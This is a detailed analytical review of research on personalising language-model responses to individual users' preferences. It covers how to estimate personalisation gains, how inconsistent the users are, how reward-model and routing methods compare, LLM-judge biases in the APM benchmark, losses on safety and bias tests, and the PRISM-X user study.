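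Zhang and colleagues prove that the gain is never negative and say it is typically positive when preferences differ. The second claim is a bit optimistic, because a difference only matters if it changes which response is best for someone. If six users preferred the short answer with probability 0.95 and four with probability 0.55, their preferences would differ a lot, but the short answer would still be best for all ten, so the gain would be zero. Li and Brunskill (2026) make the same point about medical treatments and teaching methods in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*.

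The comparison also works for more than two options. A developer with 20 style variants would compare the average score when every user gets the best single variant with the average score when each user gets their own best variant.

### Users who contradict themselves

Mara picks the long answer a tenth of the time, and her stored preference doesn't predict when, so even perfect personalisation can't always give her the answer she prefers. The next table keeps the six-to-four split between users and changes only how often each user picks their usual favourite.

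| Users pick their usual favourite | Same answer for everyone | Personalised | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 60% | 100% | 40 points |
| 90% | 58% | 90% | 32 points |
| 70% | 54% | 70% | 16 points |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 8 points |

So inconsistency in a user's preferences lowers both the best achievable performance and the gain from personalisation. Some of this inconsistency may have a cause that a service could learn, such as Mara wanting longer answers about contracts than about spreadsheets.

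Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether people have stable preferences before personalising to them. They describe four kinds of consistency, each with its own test:

- Temporal: the person judges the same item again on another occasion.
- Framing: the person judges the same content in different words.
- Order: the person sees the same options in a different order.
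- Cross-item: the person judges several items that should all reflect one preference.

People can fail these tests. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But the tests can't detect when people understand the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean supportive, and both may score consistently. In that case, Ghafouri and colleagues would improve the question before personalising anything.

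### Estimating the gain from labels

One label per user isn't enough to estimate the gain from personalisation, because it makes every user look perfectly consistent. Suppose ten users each choose the short answer with probability 0.7, so the true gain is zero. Typically, seven will choose the short answer and three the long one. If we treat those choices as fixed preferences, giving everyone the short answer matches 70% of users and personalising matches 100%, an apparent gain of 30 points that is entirely noise.

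Collecting a second label from each user reveals the problem. If the service picks each user's answer from the first label, the second label agrees with that answer only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Personalising from one label would be worse than giving everyone the short answer, which is right 70% of the time. In the earlier split of six users against four, the disagreement is real, because the second label agrees 82% of the time, while giving everyone the same answer would be right only 58% of the time.

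A developer could ask 50 people to compare a short and a long answer to each of ten different prompts, which is less tedious than answering the same question repeatedly. The developer would use five of the prompts to choose a length for each person and one for the whole group, then check how well those choices match people's preferences on the other five. This takes 500 comparisons and no training, but it only tests length, and people who agree about length may still disagree about tone.

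Li and Brunskill's test is a more thorough version of this. It learns a personalised rule and the best single choice on one part of the data, then measures the difference between them on another part. It rotates the parts and repeats the process over many random splits, because the result from a single split can depend on how the data was divided. In data from a depression trial, their test found no significant benefit from personalising the treatment, in line with earlier work. A simpler test that split the data in half once found a significant benefit in 8% of random splits.

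When the same test was applied to joke ratings from 48,447 people, choosing among ten jokes for each person raised the average rating by 0.134 out of 5, compared with giving everyone the most popular joke. The margin of error was about 0.02, so the gain is real, but it may be too small to justify building a personalisation system. For nearly 200,000 students on online courses, personalising the choice among several behavioural interventions changed completion rates by an estimated 0.18 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.26 points.

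A null result from this test applies only to the kind of rule tested, so another rule or better data about users might still produce a gain. The test's guarantees also assume that one choice is best on average, so they don't cover cases where users split evenly between two responses, which is when personalisation could help most.

### Disagreement in three datasets

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures disagreement in three datasets and then tests eight methods on them, so its results show whether the measures predict how much personalisation helps. P-SOUPS is synthetic, and its simulated users have opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. TL;DR contains people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post, and the paper uses only the five annotators who had labelled the most. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models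 act as the users.

They call a pair of responses contested if any user disagrees with the others, and highly contested if at least 30% of users disagree with the majority. They took a majority vote on every pair and counted how often it matched each user's own choice.

| Dataset | Users | Contested | Highly contested | Majority vote matches a user's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
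| TL;DR | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

The share of contested pairs is easy to compute but depends on the number of users, since adding users can only raise it. The majority-vote figure is closer to the gain calculation. On P-SOUPS, even an ideal model without personalisation would be wrong for each user 41% to 49% of the time. The simulated users never contradict themselves, so personalisation could in principle remove all of those errors. On TL;DR, the same calculation gives an error rate of 13% to 19%. Some of that error must come from annotators' own inconsistency, which Dong and colleagues couldn't measure because no annotator had labelled the same pair twice.

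### How the eight methods compared

All the methods had to predict which of two responses a user would prefer, so guessing scores 50%. Most of them started from Llama-2-7B. The results below are for the largest training sets, which had 100,000 pairs for Personal-LLM, 35,000 for TL;DR and 50,000 for P-SOUPS. The first two methods don't personalise.

| Method | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
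| Existing reward model, no further training | 51% | 65% | 62% |
| Pooled reward model | 49% | 64% | 74% |
| Retrieval | 48% | 49% | 51% |
| User ID written in the prompt | 50% | 61% | 72% |
| Variational method | 62% | 64% | 74% |
| GPO | 51% | 59% | 81% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 80% | 62% | 86% |
| Reward model with user embeddings | 86% | 68% | 88% |

The reward model with user embeddings, adapted from P-DPO, did best on all three datasets. It beat separate reward models by up to 6 points, presumably because it could also learn from other users' labels. But it needed plenty of data to beat them. With 1,000 pairs from P-SOUPS, it scored 55%, while separate models already scored 74%.

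User embeddings gained 37 points over the pooled model on P-SOUPS, 14 on Personal-LLM and 4 on TL;DR. Ranking the datasets by their share of contested pairs gives the same order. Ranking them by their share of highly contested pairs puts TL;DR ahead of Personal-LLM, so that measure predicted these gains less well, but three datasets are too few to settle which measure is better.

The TL;DR results also suggest that, with data like this, developers could gain more from improving the general model than from personalisation. The pooled model matched the annotators' choices 64% of the time, while the majority vote matched them at least 81% of the time. The pooled model often failed to predict what the majority wanted, so most of its errors had little to do with individual taste.

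Retrieval did no better than guessing. For each new pair, the system added the user's three labelled pairs with the most similar prompts to the language model's prompt, and the model predicted which response the user would prefer. Dong and colleagues think the model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 2023, was too weak to pick up subtle preferences from examples. Current models are far better at learning from a prompt. The test also measured prediction rather than personalised answers, so it is weak evidence against the retrieval systems in the previous section.

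Other features of the experiment favour methods that train on each user's labels. Each dataset had only five to eight users, with thousands of labels per user, whereas a real service may have thousands of users with a handful of labels each. In two of the datasets, the users were simulated and never changed their minds. The experiment also measured only how well the reward models predicted choices, so we don't know whether a language model trained with them would write answers that people preferred.

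### GPO and new users

*Group Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced GPO for groups of people, and it works the same way for individuals. GPO did poorly on P-SOUPS and TL;DR, but it was the best method for new users in the one dataset where Dong and colleagues tested them.

A language model turns each prompt and response into a vector. A second, much smaller network (a six-layer transformer in Dong and colleagues' version) then learns to predict preferences from examples. At each training step, the system picks a user at random and splits that user's data into two parts. The network receives the preferences in one part, called the context, and predicts those in the other. The size of the context varies so that the network learns to work with both few and many examples. After enough steps with different users, it can predict a new user's preferences by using that user's labels as the context,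 with no further training.

Dong and colleagues gave each method 30, 100 or 300 labelled pairs from each new user in Personal-LLM:

| Method | 30 pairs | 100 pairs | 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Most similar existing user's reward model | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Pooled model, trained further on the new pairs | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

With only 100 pairs, GPO matched the 85% scored by a separate reward model trained on a new user's full data, which was far more than 300 pairs. Using the most similar user's reward model hardly helped, perhaps because a new user had only a few existing users to match. Training the pooled model further on the new pairs made it slightly worse, though it only went through them once.

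It would be risky to expect this from GPO on other datasets. On P-SOUPS it was no better than guessing, even for users it had trained on, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the strong disagreement between users. Even 30 labelled pairs is a lot to ask of a new user, and later methods are designed to work with fewer.

### The user who disagrees with the majority

One of the eight users in Personal-LLM, user 8, agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. The pooled model was right about this user's choices 35% of the time. The other methods varied widely:

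| Method | User 8 | Lowest accuracy among the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 35% | 58% |
| Variational method | 35% | 58% |
| Reward model with user embeddings | 57% | 83% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 71% | 73% |
| GPO | 81% | 46% |

User embeddings gave the best average but only partly fixed the problem. They were right for user 8 57% of the time, while reversing every prediction of the pooled model would have been right about 65% of the time. The other users' labels improved the method's average but probably pulled its predictions for user 8 towards the majority. GPO did best for user 8 but was worse than guessing for two other users.

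The variational method scored exactly the same as the pooled model for all eight users. Unless the results contain a copying error, the users' vectors probably had no effect on the output of the method's reward model, a failure that Kim and Kim later studied.

Average accuracy hides all of this, because in a service with thousands of users, someone like user 8 would hardly affect the average. A developer should report results for the worst-served users too, and can find likely candidates before training by checking who disagrees most often with the majority vote.

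### Losses on safety and reasoning

Training a reward model on personal preferences can make it worse at other things. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that did well on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses in areas such as safety and reasoning. They trained it further on each dataset. They report that its performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%, and they call this loss a personalisation tax.

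| Further training | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | 82% | 77% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled model | 70% | 58% |
| Personal-LLM, separate models | 88% | 83% |
| Personal-LLM, pooled model | 83% | 75% |
| TL;DR, separate models | 93% | 84% |
| TL;DR, pooled model | 87% | 83% |

The name is misleading, because the pooled models lost more than the separate ones on every dataset. On P-SOUPS, the pooled model lost 22 points on safety, while the separate models lost 10. The loss seems to come from training on these labels at all, rather than from fitting models to individuals. Contradictory labels may make it worse, since the pooled model on P-SOUPS had to fit users who wanted opposite things and learned nothing useful about their preferences.

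The losses are still a reason for anyone training on preference data to repeat the safety tests after training, and to run them on a pooled model trained on the same labels. Without that control, it's easy to blame personalisation for damage that any training on the data would have caused.

### How much real people's rankings differ

Dong and colleagues' only human data came from five annotators who judged summaries. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) looked at 115 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. They ranked the models by each user's votes alone and compared each ranking with the one based on everyone's votes.

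Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models with two methods. Elo, which comes from chess, adjusts the ratings of the two compared models a little after each vote, while the Bradley-Terry model is fitted to all the votes at once. The average correlation between a user's personal ranking and the global one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry. With Bradley-Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that the global ranking is misleading for most users.

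Their data don't establish this, because the personal rankings rest on very few votes. Everyone in the study had voted at least 25 times, but with 20 models, 25 votes put each model in only two or three comparisons on average. Even if all 115 people had the same preferences, their personal rankings would differ a lot by chance. The large difference between the two methods also suggests noise, since Elo changes ratings gradually, while Bradley-Terry can give a model an extreme rating after a couple of losses. Bradley-Terry's lower correlation may just reflect greater sensitivity to noise, although Gârbacea and colleagues take it as a sign of greater sensitivity to individual preferences.

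One check would be to simulate 115 users who all share the global preferences, give them the same number of votes on the same pairs of models as the real users, and compute the correlations again. Real disagreement would make the observed correlations lower than the simulated ones. Another check would be to split each user's votes in half and see whether the two halves agree with each other more than with the global ranking.

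Gârbacea and colleagues found some evidence that users really differ. They predicted each user's ratings of models from the topics and style of that user's prompts. Their error was lower than when using the average ratings, by 35% for Elo ratings and 12% for Bradley-Terry ratings. However, they tested this on 18 users and chose the prediction model's design by its results on the same 18, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

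*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that fitting one Bradley-Terry model to everyone treats differences between users as noise around a shared ranking. Fitting a separate model to each user's few votes instead treats noise in those votes as personal taste.

Labels from several people on the same item avoid some of these difficulties. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), the majority label of three annotators matched an annotator's own label 80% of the time for harmlessness and 77% for helpfulness. These figures understate disagreement because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority, so the match rate can't be below 67% if all three annotators count equally. But a language model that saw examples of a person's earlier judgements predicted their new ones only 49% and 53% of the time, respectively. With eight examples, using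 the person's own judgements instead of someone else's raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points. People may well disagree more than a given method can predict.

Some of the disagreement is related to characteristics that a service can observe without any user history, such as language. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 models from the same website, now called Arena. Most votes for one model over another were cancelled out by an opposing vote. This alone is weak evidence that tastes differ, since votes between two equally good models would cancel out even if everyone had the same taste. But the models' scores were much further apart within a language than in the global ranking, so people who wrote in the same language agreed more than users overall about which models were better. Grouping the votes randomly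 or by task did not produce nearly as large a spread.

The votes aren't linked to user identities, so they can't show whether two people who write in the same language also disagree with each other. But a service can tell a user's language from the first prompt. If most of the disagreement disappears once users are grouped by language, a separate default for each language would provide most of the benefit of personalisation without storing anything about Mara or Idris.

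## Testing the three methods on hidden style preferences

When users do want different styles, a service needs a way to check whether each of them got the right one. Researchers often ask an LLM judge to rate how personalised an answer is, but Spohn and colleagues found that these ratings can be badly misleading. They had Qwen-3.5-27B answer 100 prompts, first without added instructions and then with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well. The judge's average personalisation score rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10, even though the model had no information about any user.

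Their benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM), is designed so that a model can't score higher just by sounding personal. They used it to compare adapted versions of routing, user embeddings and retrieval, with the same simulated users and judge for all three.

### Judges that reward the appearance of personalisation

The judge experiment also included a much smaller model and an instruction to be warm. None of the four setups had any information about users.

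| Setup | Quality | Personalisation, judge knows nothing about the user | Personalisation, judge sees random user traits | Average over ten styles, half of the ratings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 5.52 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B, told to act as if it knew the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 5.42 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B, told to be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 5.48 |
| Qwen-3.5-0.8B | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 5.40 |

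Giving the judge a list of user traits made the trick much less effective but didn't stop it from working. The judge also still confused personalisation with quality. The larger model scored 4.87 and the smaller one 3.41, although neither had personalised anything. If a personalisation method also improved answers in general, its developer could easily mistake that improvement for personalisation.

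For the last column, the judge rated how strongly each answer showed each of ten styles. About half of the ratings, chosen at random, were reversed before averaging, so that an 8 became a 3. The results were all close to the midpoint of 5.5, which Spohn and colleagues take as confirmation that this kind of score resists both problems. It does, but random reversals would also give a perfectly personalised answer a score of about 5.5. The score can detect personalisation only if the reversals depend on the user, as they do in APM.

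### How APM hides the preferences

Ten attributes, such as "verbose", "anxious" and "tech-savvy", describe how APM's simulated users write their prompts. Spohn and colleagues chose them from 97 candidates with the same procedure that produced their ten style axes for answers. By default, each user has one active attribute, and a language model creates the user's history by rewriting ordinary prompts to either show or avoid it.

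A hidden matrix $C$ determines which answers each kind of user likes. It pairs every attribute with one style axis and gives the pair a random sign. In one run, anxious users may want persuasive answers. In the next, they may want answers that avoid being casual. The pairing has no meaning, so a method can't get anywhere by assuming that anxious people like gentle answers. It has to learn the links from the training users. The score that user $u$ gives to response $y$ is

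$$r(u,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{10} (C a_u)_j\, \mathcal{J}_j(y)$$

where $a_u$ lists the user's attributes (1 for the active one if the user shows it, −1 if the user avoids it, and 0 for the rest) and $\mathcal{J}_j(y)$ is the judge's rating, from 1 to 10, of how strongly the response follows style $j$. The judge never has to decide whether an answer suits a particular person.

Now take a response $y_0$ from a model that ignores the user's history. If every entry of $C$ averages zero, and $C$ is independent of the user, the prompt and the response, then

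$$\mathbb{E}[r(u,y_0)] = \mathbb{E}\big[a_u^\top\, \mathbb{E}[C]^\top \mathcal{J}(y_0)\big] = 0$$

This holds for any judge, however biased, because each rating is as likely to count against the response as for it. Suppose Mara's attribute is linked to persuasiveness, and an unpersonalised answer gets a rating of 6 for it:

| Response | If Mara likes persuasive answers | If she dislikes them | Average |
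|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalised, rated 6 both times | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| Personalised, rated 9 and then 2 | +9 | −2 | +3.5 |

If the judge rated everything one point too high, the first row would become +7 and −7, and the second +10 and −3, but neither average would change.

A second theorem covers comparisons between two responses. If neither model uses the history and the mapping is equally likely to have either sign, each model should win half the time, with ties counted as half a win. An unpersonalised model's expected win-loss ratio is therefore about 1.

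Both guarantees hold on average over all possible mappings, and the experiments drew ten, so some noise remains. They also apply only to models that ignore the history. No person rated the answers, and the size of a personalised method's gain still depends on how well the judge, gpt-oss-120b, recognises each style. Spohn and colleagues chose this model partly because its ratings for following a style and for avoiding it moved in opposite directions and added up to roughly 11, as they should.

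### The retrieval and embedding arms

The router is the one described earlier, with 4,000 training users and two prompts in each history. The test used another 1,000 users.

The retrieval arm uses a text encoder to find the three closest matches to Mara's prompts among those of the training users, whose preferences are recorded. One version adds the retrieved examples to the prompt, and the other adds a style summary written by a language model.

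In the embedding arm, a frozen text encoder turns Mara's prompts into a vector, and a small network called a projector turns that vector into a soft prompt of one token. DPO trains the projector together with a LoRA adapter on the language model.

The paper's descriptions of the encoder and projector don't fully agree. The discussion of the results names BGE-M3 as the encoder, while the list of settings names BGE-large, a different model, with a multilayer perceptron as the projector. Anyone who wants to reproduce the result would have to ask which encoder was used.

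This arm computes each vector from prompts instead of looking it up by user ID, so its results are weak evidence about P-DPO. They are still relevant to services that need embeddings for people who have never rated anything.

### Results on two language models

Each method's responses were compared with unpersonalised ones from the same language model. A win-loss ratio of $r$ means that, excluding ties, a share $r/(1+r)$ of users scored the personalised response higher, so a ratio of 1.79 corresponds to 64%. The average gain is the average difference between the two scores.

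| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: ratio | Share of untied users | Average gain | Qwen-3.5-27B: ratio | Share of untied users | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 1.01 | 50% | +0.01 | 1.04 | 51% | +0.02 |
| Retrieval, examples | 0.99 | 50% | +0.01 | 1.17 | 54% | +0.22 |
| Retrieval, summary | 0.98 | 49% | −0.02 | 1.16 | 54% | +0.26 |
| User embedding | 1.00 | 50% | −0.01 | not reported | – | – |
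| Routing | 1.40 | 58% | +0.65 | 1.79 | 64% | +1.11 |
| Oracle router | 1.64 | 62% | +1.00 | 2.88 | 74% | +1.93 |

Routing clearly did best on both models. Retrieval probably helped slightly on Qwen. Its gain had a standard deviation of 0.08 across the ten mappings, so the standard error of the mean was about 0.03. On Llama, neither retrieval nor the embedding had a measurable effect.

There is no result for the embedding on Qwen. Retrieval also failed on Llama but improved on Qwen, the stronger model, so we can't rule out that the embedding would have too. The paper's conclusion that the embedding fails to beat an unpersonalised model is based on one language model and one training setup.

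Even the oracle router's responses lost for 26% of untied users on Qwen and 38% on Llama. Spohn and colleagues point out that short factual questions leave little room for style, and that an unpersonalised answer sometimes matches the user's preference by luck. A smaller model may also follow style instructions less well, which would explain most of the difference between the two models. The router achieved 65% of the oracle's average gain on Llama and 58% on Qwen, so it was apparently no worse at choosing instructions for Llama, but the instructions had less effect.

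The router can output only one label, so giving each user two active attributes instead of one made its task harder. Its average gain fell to 0.71 on Qwen and 0.32 on Llama, although the oracle's also fell, to 1.35 and 0.73. The embedding's ratio on Llama was 1.07 in this test, still within the noise.

### More users and longer histories

Using Qwen, Spohn and colleagues then varied the number of training users and the length of the histories. The oracle router's gain was 1.93 in every setting.

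| Training users | Earlier prompts per user | Routing | Retrieval, examples | Retrieval, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | +0.38 | +0.17 | +0.16 |
| 4,000 | 1 | +0.76 | +0.18 | +0.05 |
| 4,000 | 2 | +1.11 | +0.22 | +0.26 |
| 4,000 | 4 | +1.50 | +0.23 | +0.40 |

The router needs many training users. With 500, its win-loss ratio was 1.23, so 55% of users whose results weren't tied were better off, only slightly more than with retrieval. A small service might gain little from routing at first, especially if its labels are noisier than the simulated ones.

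The router achieved 39% of the oracle's gain with one prompt in each user's history and 78% with four. The paper attributes the remaining gap to the training labels at one point and to short histories in its conclusion. Short histories are the better supported explanation, since two more prompts per user raised the gain by 0.39, while the best labelling rule raised it by only 0.22.

### Fewer styles to choose from

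The next experiment changed the number of user attributes and style axes together.

| Attributes and axes | Routing | Oracle router | Retrieval, examples | Retrieval, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2.47 | +2.43 | +0.75 | +0.38 |
| 4 | +2.32 | +2.29 | +0.33 | +0.46 |
| 6 | +1.91 | +2.12 | +0.37 | +0.58 |
| 8 | +1.39 | +2.04 | +0.20 | +0.44 |
| 10 | +1.11 | +1.93 | +0.22 | +0.26 |

With two or four axes, the router did as well as the oracle (its slight lead must be noise). This is partly because the 4,000 training users were divided among fewer labels, with about 1,000 users per label for two axes and 200 for ten.

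Removing an axis from this experiment also removed the users who cared about it, so the results don't show that a service should offer only four styles. A real service would still have those users after dropping the style they like, and its developer would have to weigh the router's better accuracy against the number of people left without a suitable option.

### Why retrieval gained so little

Spohn and colleagues blame the language model's limited ability to interpret retrieved examples, rather than the retriever. As evidence, they cite that results improved from Llama to Qwen and that adding training users had only a small effect.

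The second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because we should expect fairly flat results as the pool of training users grows, whether the retriever matches people by style or by topic. If the 20 possible preferences were evenly spread, about 25 of 500 training users would share Mara's. The arm retrieves only three matches, so a retriever that recognised style would already have plenty of suitable people to choose from. A retriever that matched by topic would also gain little from a larger pool, since it would just find people whose topics were even closer to hers.

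The retriever is a likely weak point. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) tested 40 ways of representing text on tasks that depend on style. One task is to match texts by style when the options include a misleading text on the same topic. BGE-large, the encoder listed for retrieval, got 5.3% right, compared with 44.2% for StyleDistance, an encoder trained to separate style from content. If the retriever chose three people because they ask about the same things as Mara, their preferences would be unrelated to hers, and even an excellent language model couldn't infer her preference from theirs.

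The history results partly support Spohn and colleagues. Longer histories improved the summary version from 0.05 to 0.40 but barely changed the version with raw examples. If both versions used the same matches, the difference must come from how well the language model could use what it was given. One could separate the two explanations by retrieving three training users known to share the test user's preference. If Llama's results still didn't improve, the problem would be the language model.

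Llama-3.1-8B can use retrieved preferences in other settings. *EXACT* (2026) describes a method that finds the most similar prompt in the user's own history and adds the preference attributes associated with it. With Llama-3.1-8B, this method modelled the user's preferences with 65.1% accuracy, compared with 57.4% when the same attributes were used for every prompt. Two other models of similar size also improved, by 6.5 and 8.8 points. The retrieved preferences are already written out as attributes and belong to the right person, so the language model has much less to work out.

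### Why the embedding failed

Spohn and colleagues suggest that DPO gave the embedding a noisy signal and that the frozen encoder's vectors mostly represent meaning rather than style. The STEB result for BGE-large fits the second explanation. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, found a similar weakness with opinions. They gave encoders a person's statement, a second expressing the same view in different words, and a third expressing the opposite view in nearly the same words. BGE-large placed the statement with the same view closer to the original only 6.3% of the time.

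But these tests measure which texts the encoder places close together, whereas the projector can learn to pick out whatever part of the vector is useful. Rivera Soto and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers on frozen vectors to predict linguistic features, each divided into five equally common levels. The classifiers were right 47.2% of the time with BGE-large and 53.9% with ModernBERT-base, the router's base encoder, before any fine-tuning. Guessing would give 20%. So BGE-large's vectors contain a fair amount of information about style, not much less than ModernBERT's.

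With enough labels, a projection of frozen vectors can work well for preferences. When votes on a topic were available, Blair and colleagues found that learning such a projection outperformed retraining the encoder on synthetic examples. Their data concerned political and social opinions, where style is a distraction, so the result doesn't directly apply to style preferences.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a closer counterexample in *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* They also used a frozen BGE encoder, a small trained projector and a loss similar to DPO's. Compared with an unpersonalised model, their method raised ROUGE-1 from 0.497 to 0.523 on LaMP's tweets and from 0.146 to 0.167 on its headlines. However, their encoder's input was a written profile of the user instead of raw prompts, and the preferred response in each training pair was text the user had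 written. The unpersonalised model also had no training on these tasks, so some of the gain may come from learning what tweets and headlines look like in general.

The frozen encoder is evidently not enough to explain the failure. Besides fine-tuning its encoder, the router learned from an explicit label for each user and made three passes through its training data, while the embedding arm made one. A third model, Nemotron-3-Super, generated the candidate responses, so Llama was probably learning from pairs written by another model. Jin and colleagues' results show how much the choice of pairs can matter for DPO.

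According to the paper's appendix, the prompts the models had to answer were also rewritten in each user's style. If this was true in training as well, the LoRA adapter could have learned to connect a prompt's wording with the preferred kind of answer, without using the soft prompt at all. It didn't, which also suggests a problem beyond the encoder, in the DPO training itself.

One test that needs little compute would be to train a classifier on the frozen BGE vectors to predict the router's 20 labels. If the classifier did nearly as well as the router, the encoder would be good enough and the problem would be in the DPO training or the single soft token. A poor result would make Spohn and colleagues' explanation look much stronger.

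### Losses on knowledge, truthfulness and bias

Spohn and colleagues also ran the personalised models on three standard tests. MMLU-Pro has difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, and BBQ measures whether a model relies on stereotypes about social groups. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to the accuracy of each unpersonalised model.

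| Model and method | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B, unpersonalised** | 33.5% | 50.4% | 92.9% |
| Retrieval, examples | −2.0 | +5.4 | −4.9 |
| Retrieval, summary | −1.6 | +0.7 | −2.5 |
| User embedding | −3.3 | +12.7 | −5.0 |
| Routing | −3.3 | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Oracle router | −2.6 | −4.2 | −6.4 |
| **Qwen-3.5-27B, unpersonalised** | 57.5% | 81.0% | 92.9% |
| Retrieval, examples | −0.3 | −4.2 | −4.6 |
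| Retrieval, summary | −2.3 | −6.4 | −7.2 |
| Routing | −4.5 | −10.5 | −14.1 |
| Oracle router | −2.5 | −6.2 | −8.2 |

The paper calls these differences generally small, which is too generous to routing on Qwen. A loss of 14.1 points on BBQ means that the share of wrong answers tripled, from 7.1% to 21.2%. The method that personalised best on Qwen also did the most damage on all three tests. (The two unpersonalised models have identical BBQ scores, which is odd for such different models, so it may be worth checking those figures before relying on them.)

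The oracle router did less harm than the trained one on Qwen, although both choose from the same 20 instructions. The trained router may have chosen harmful instructions more often. For instance, an instruction to avoid acknowledging uncertainty could push a model to name a person when the right answer is that there isn't enough information. This is a guess, but a developer can easily test it by running BBQ once for each instruction, and can then rewrite or drop those that cause the largest losses. A developer can't check embeddings as completely, because every user's vector may be different.

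The embedding raised Llama's score on TruthfulQA by 12.7 points without improving personalisation. So the training changed the model's behaviour, but not in a way that depended on the user's preferences.

### Features of the test that favour routing

The router's 20 instructions use the same ten style axes that determine the users' scores, so every user has a suitable variant and the router only has to select it. Retrieval and embeddings have no such list and must express the preference through examples, a summary or a vector. In a real service, nobody knows the axes in advance, and a router built on the wrong ones could do much worse.

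The router also had unusually rich and consistent labels, based on 20 scored responses for each training user. The same judge scored these responses and the final test, so the router may have learned some of that judge's scoring patterns. APM's theorems don't rule this out, because they cover only models that ignore the history.

Attributes would probably be harder to infer from real users' histories, because the language model that rewrote the prompts often used phrases that revealed the attribute. The phrase "nervous about" was over 6,000 times as common in anxious users' prompts as in those of users with other attributes, and "tech savvy" was 190 times as common in tech-savvy users' prompts. A text classifier can learn such phrases quickly. Users who avoid an attribute were harder to identify. For those who avoid sounding anxious, none of the most distinctive phrases was more than 11 times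 as common as in other prompts.

Most of the tests also gave each user one dominant preference, which is all that a single label can represent. This seems to matter less than one might expect, since routing stayed ahead with two attributes per user, and also when Spohn and colleagues linked each attribute to all ten style axes with varying strengths. A router can also combine options. In *MoF* (2026), the router reads the user's history and outputs weights for mixing several preference components shared by all users. Someone like Mara, who wants answers that are both short and formal, could then get some of each.

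APM's arbitrary mapping also puts retrieval at a disadvantage because it prevents a language model from applying general knowledge about people to a user's history. Outside the benchmark, a model might read Mara's terse prompts and guess that she likes terse answers, but on APM this guess is worthless by design. Such knowledge may be useful, as Gârbacea and colleagues found some sign that the topics and style of real users' prompts help predict which models they prefer. It could also lead a model to stereotype people, which is why Spohn and colleagues excluded it.

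## Testing with the people the model was personalised for

Researchers invented the users' preferences in APM, so the benchmark can test whether a method finds a preference, but not whether real people would like the result. The best people to ask are the ones whose data the model learned from, and Kirk and colleagues asked them in their PRISM-X experiment.

Their participants came from an earlier study, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, in which Kirk, Bartolo and colleagues (2024) linked people's ratings of responses to detailed profiles of the raters. Kirk and colleagues focused on controversial and value-laden subjects, where they expected people to disagree, so personalisation should have a good chance of helping. The 1,500 participants gave 68,371 ratings in 2023, about 46 each, and described in a few sentences how they wanted an AI to behave.

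Nearly two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, came back to compare four models:

- the base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no personalisation
- the same model after pooled fine-tuning on all the PRISM ratings, using DPO
- the same model after P-DPO on those ratings, with a user embedding of ten soft tokens for each person
- a model with information about the person in its prompt, but no fine-tuning.

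The fourth model came in four versions, and each participant got one at random. The prompt contained either demographic details alone, such as age and employment, or those details plus the participant's description of the AI they wanted and a profile summary. GPT-4o had written the summary from the participant's earlier ratings and conversations. The model had either 8 billion or 70 billion parameters.

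Each participant completed four rounds, one each on a subject of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. Emotional wellbeing wasn't one of PRISM's subjects, so that round tested whether the fine-tuning carried over to a new subject. In each round, participants wrote one prompt, saw all four responses side by side and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating each from 0 to 100 and bidding for a weekly subscription. The models had neutral names such as "Model A" and appeared in random order.

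The experiment didn't test routing or the retrieval of raw records. Every participant had supplied ratings for training, so the results don't apply to new users.

### Most of the gain came from pooled fine-tuning

| Measure | Prompting | Base model | Pooled fine-tuning | P-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' favourite first response | 17.7% | 22.0% | 28.5% | 31.8% |
| Odds of ranking first, relative to base | 0.80 | 1 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
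| Rating out of 100, relative to base | −3.6 | 0 | +4.3 | +5.8 |
| Weekly bid, relative to base | −$0.22 | 0 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 |

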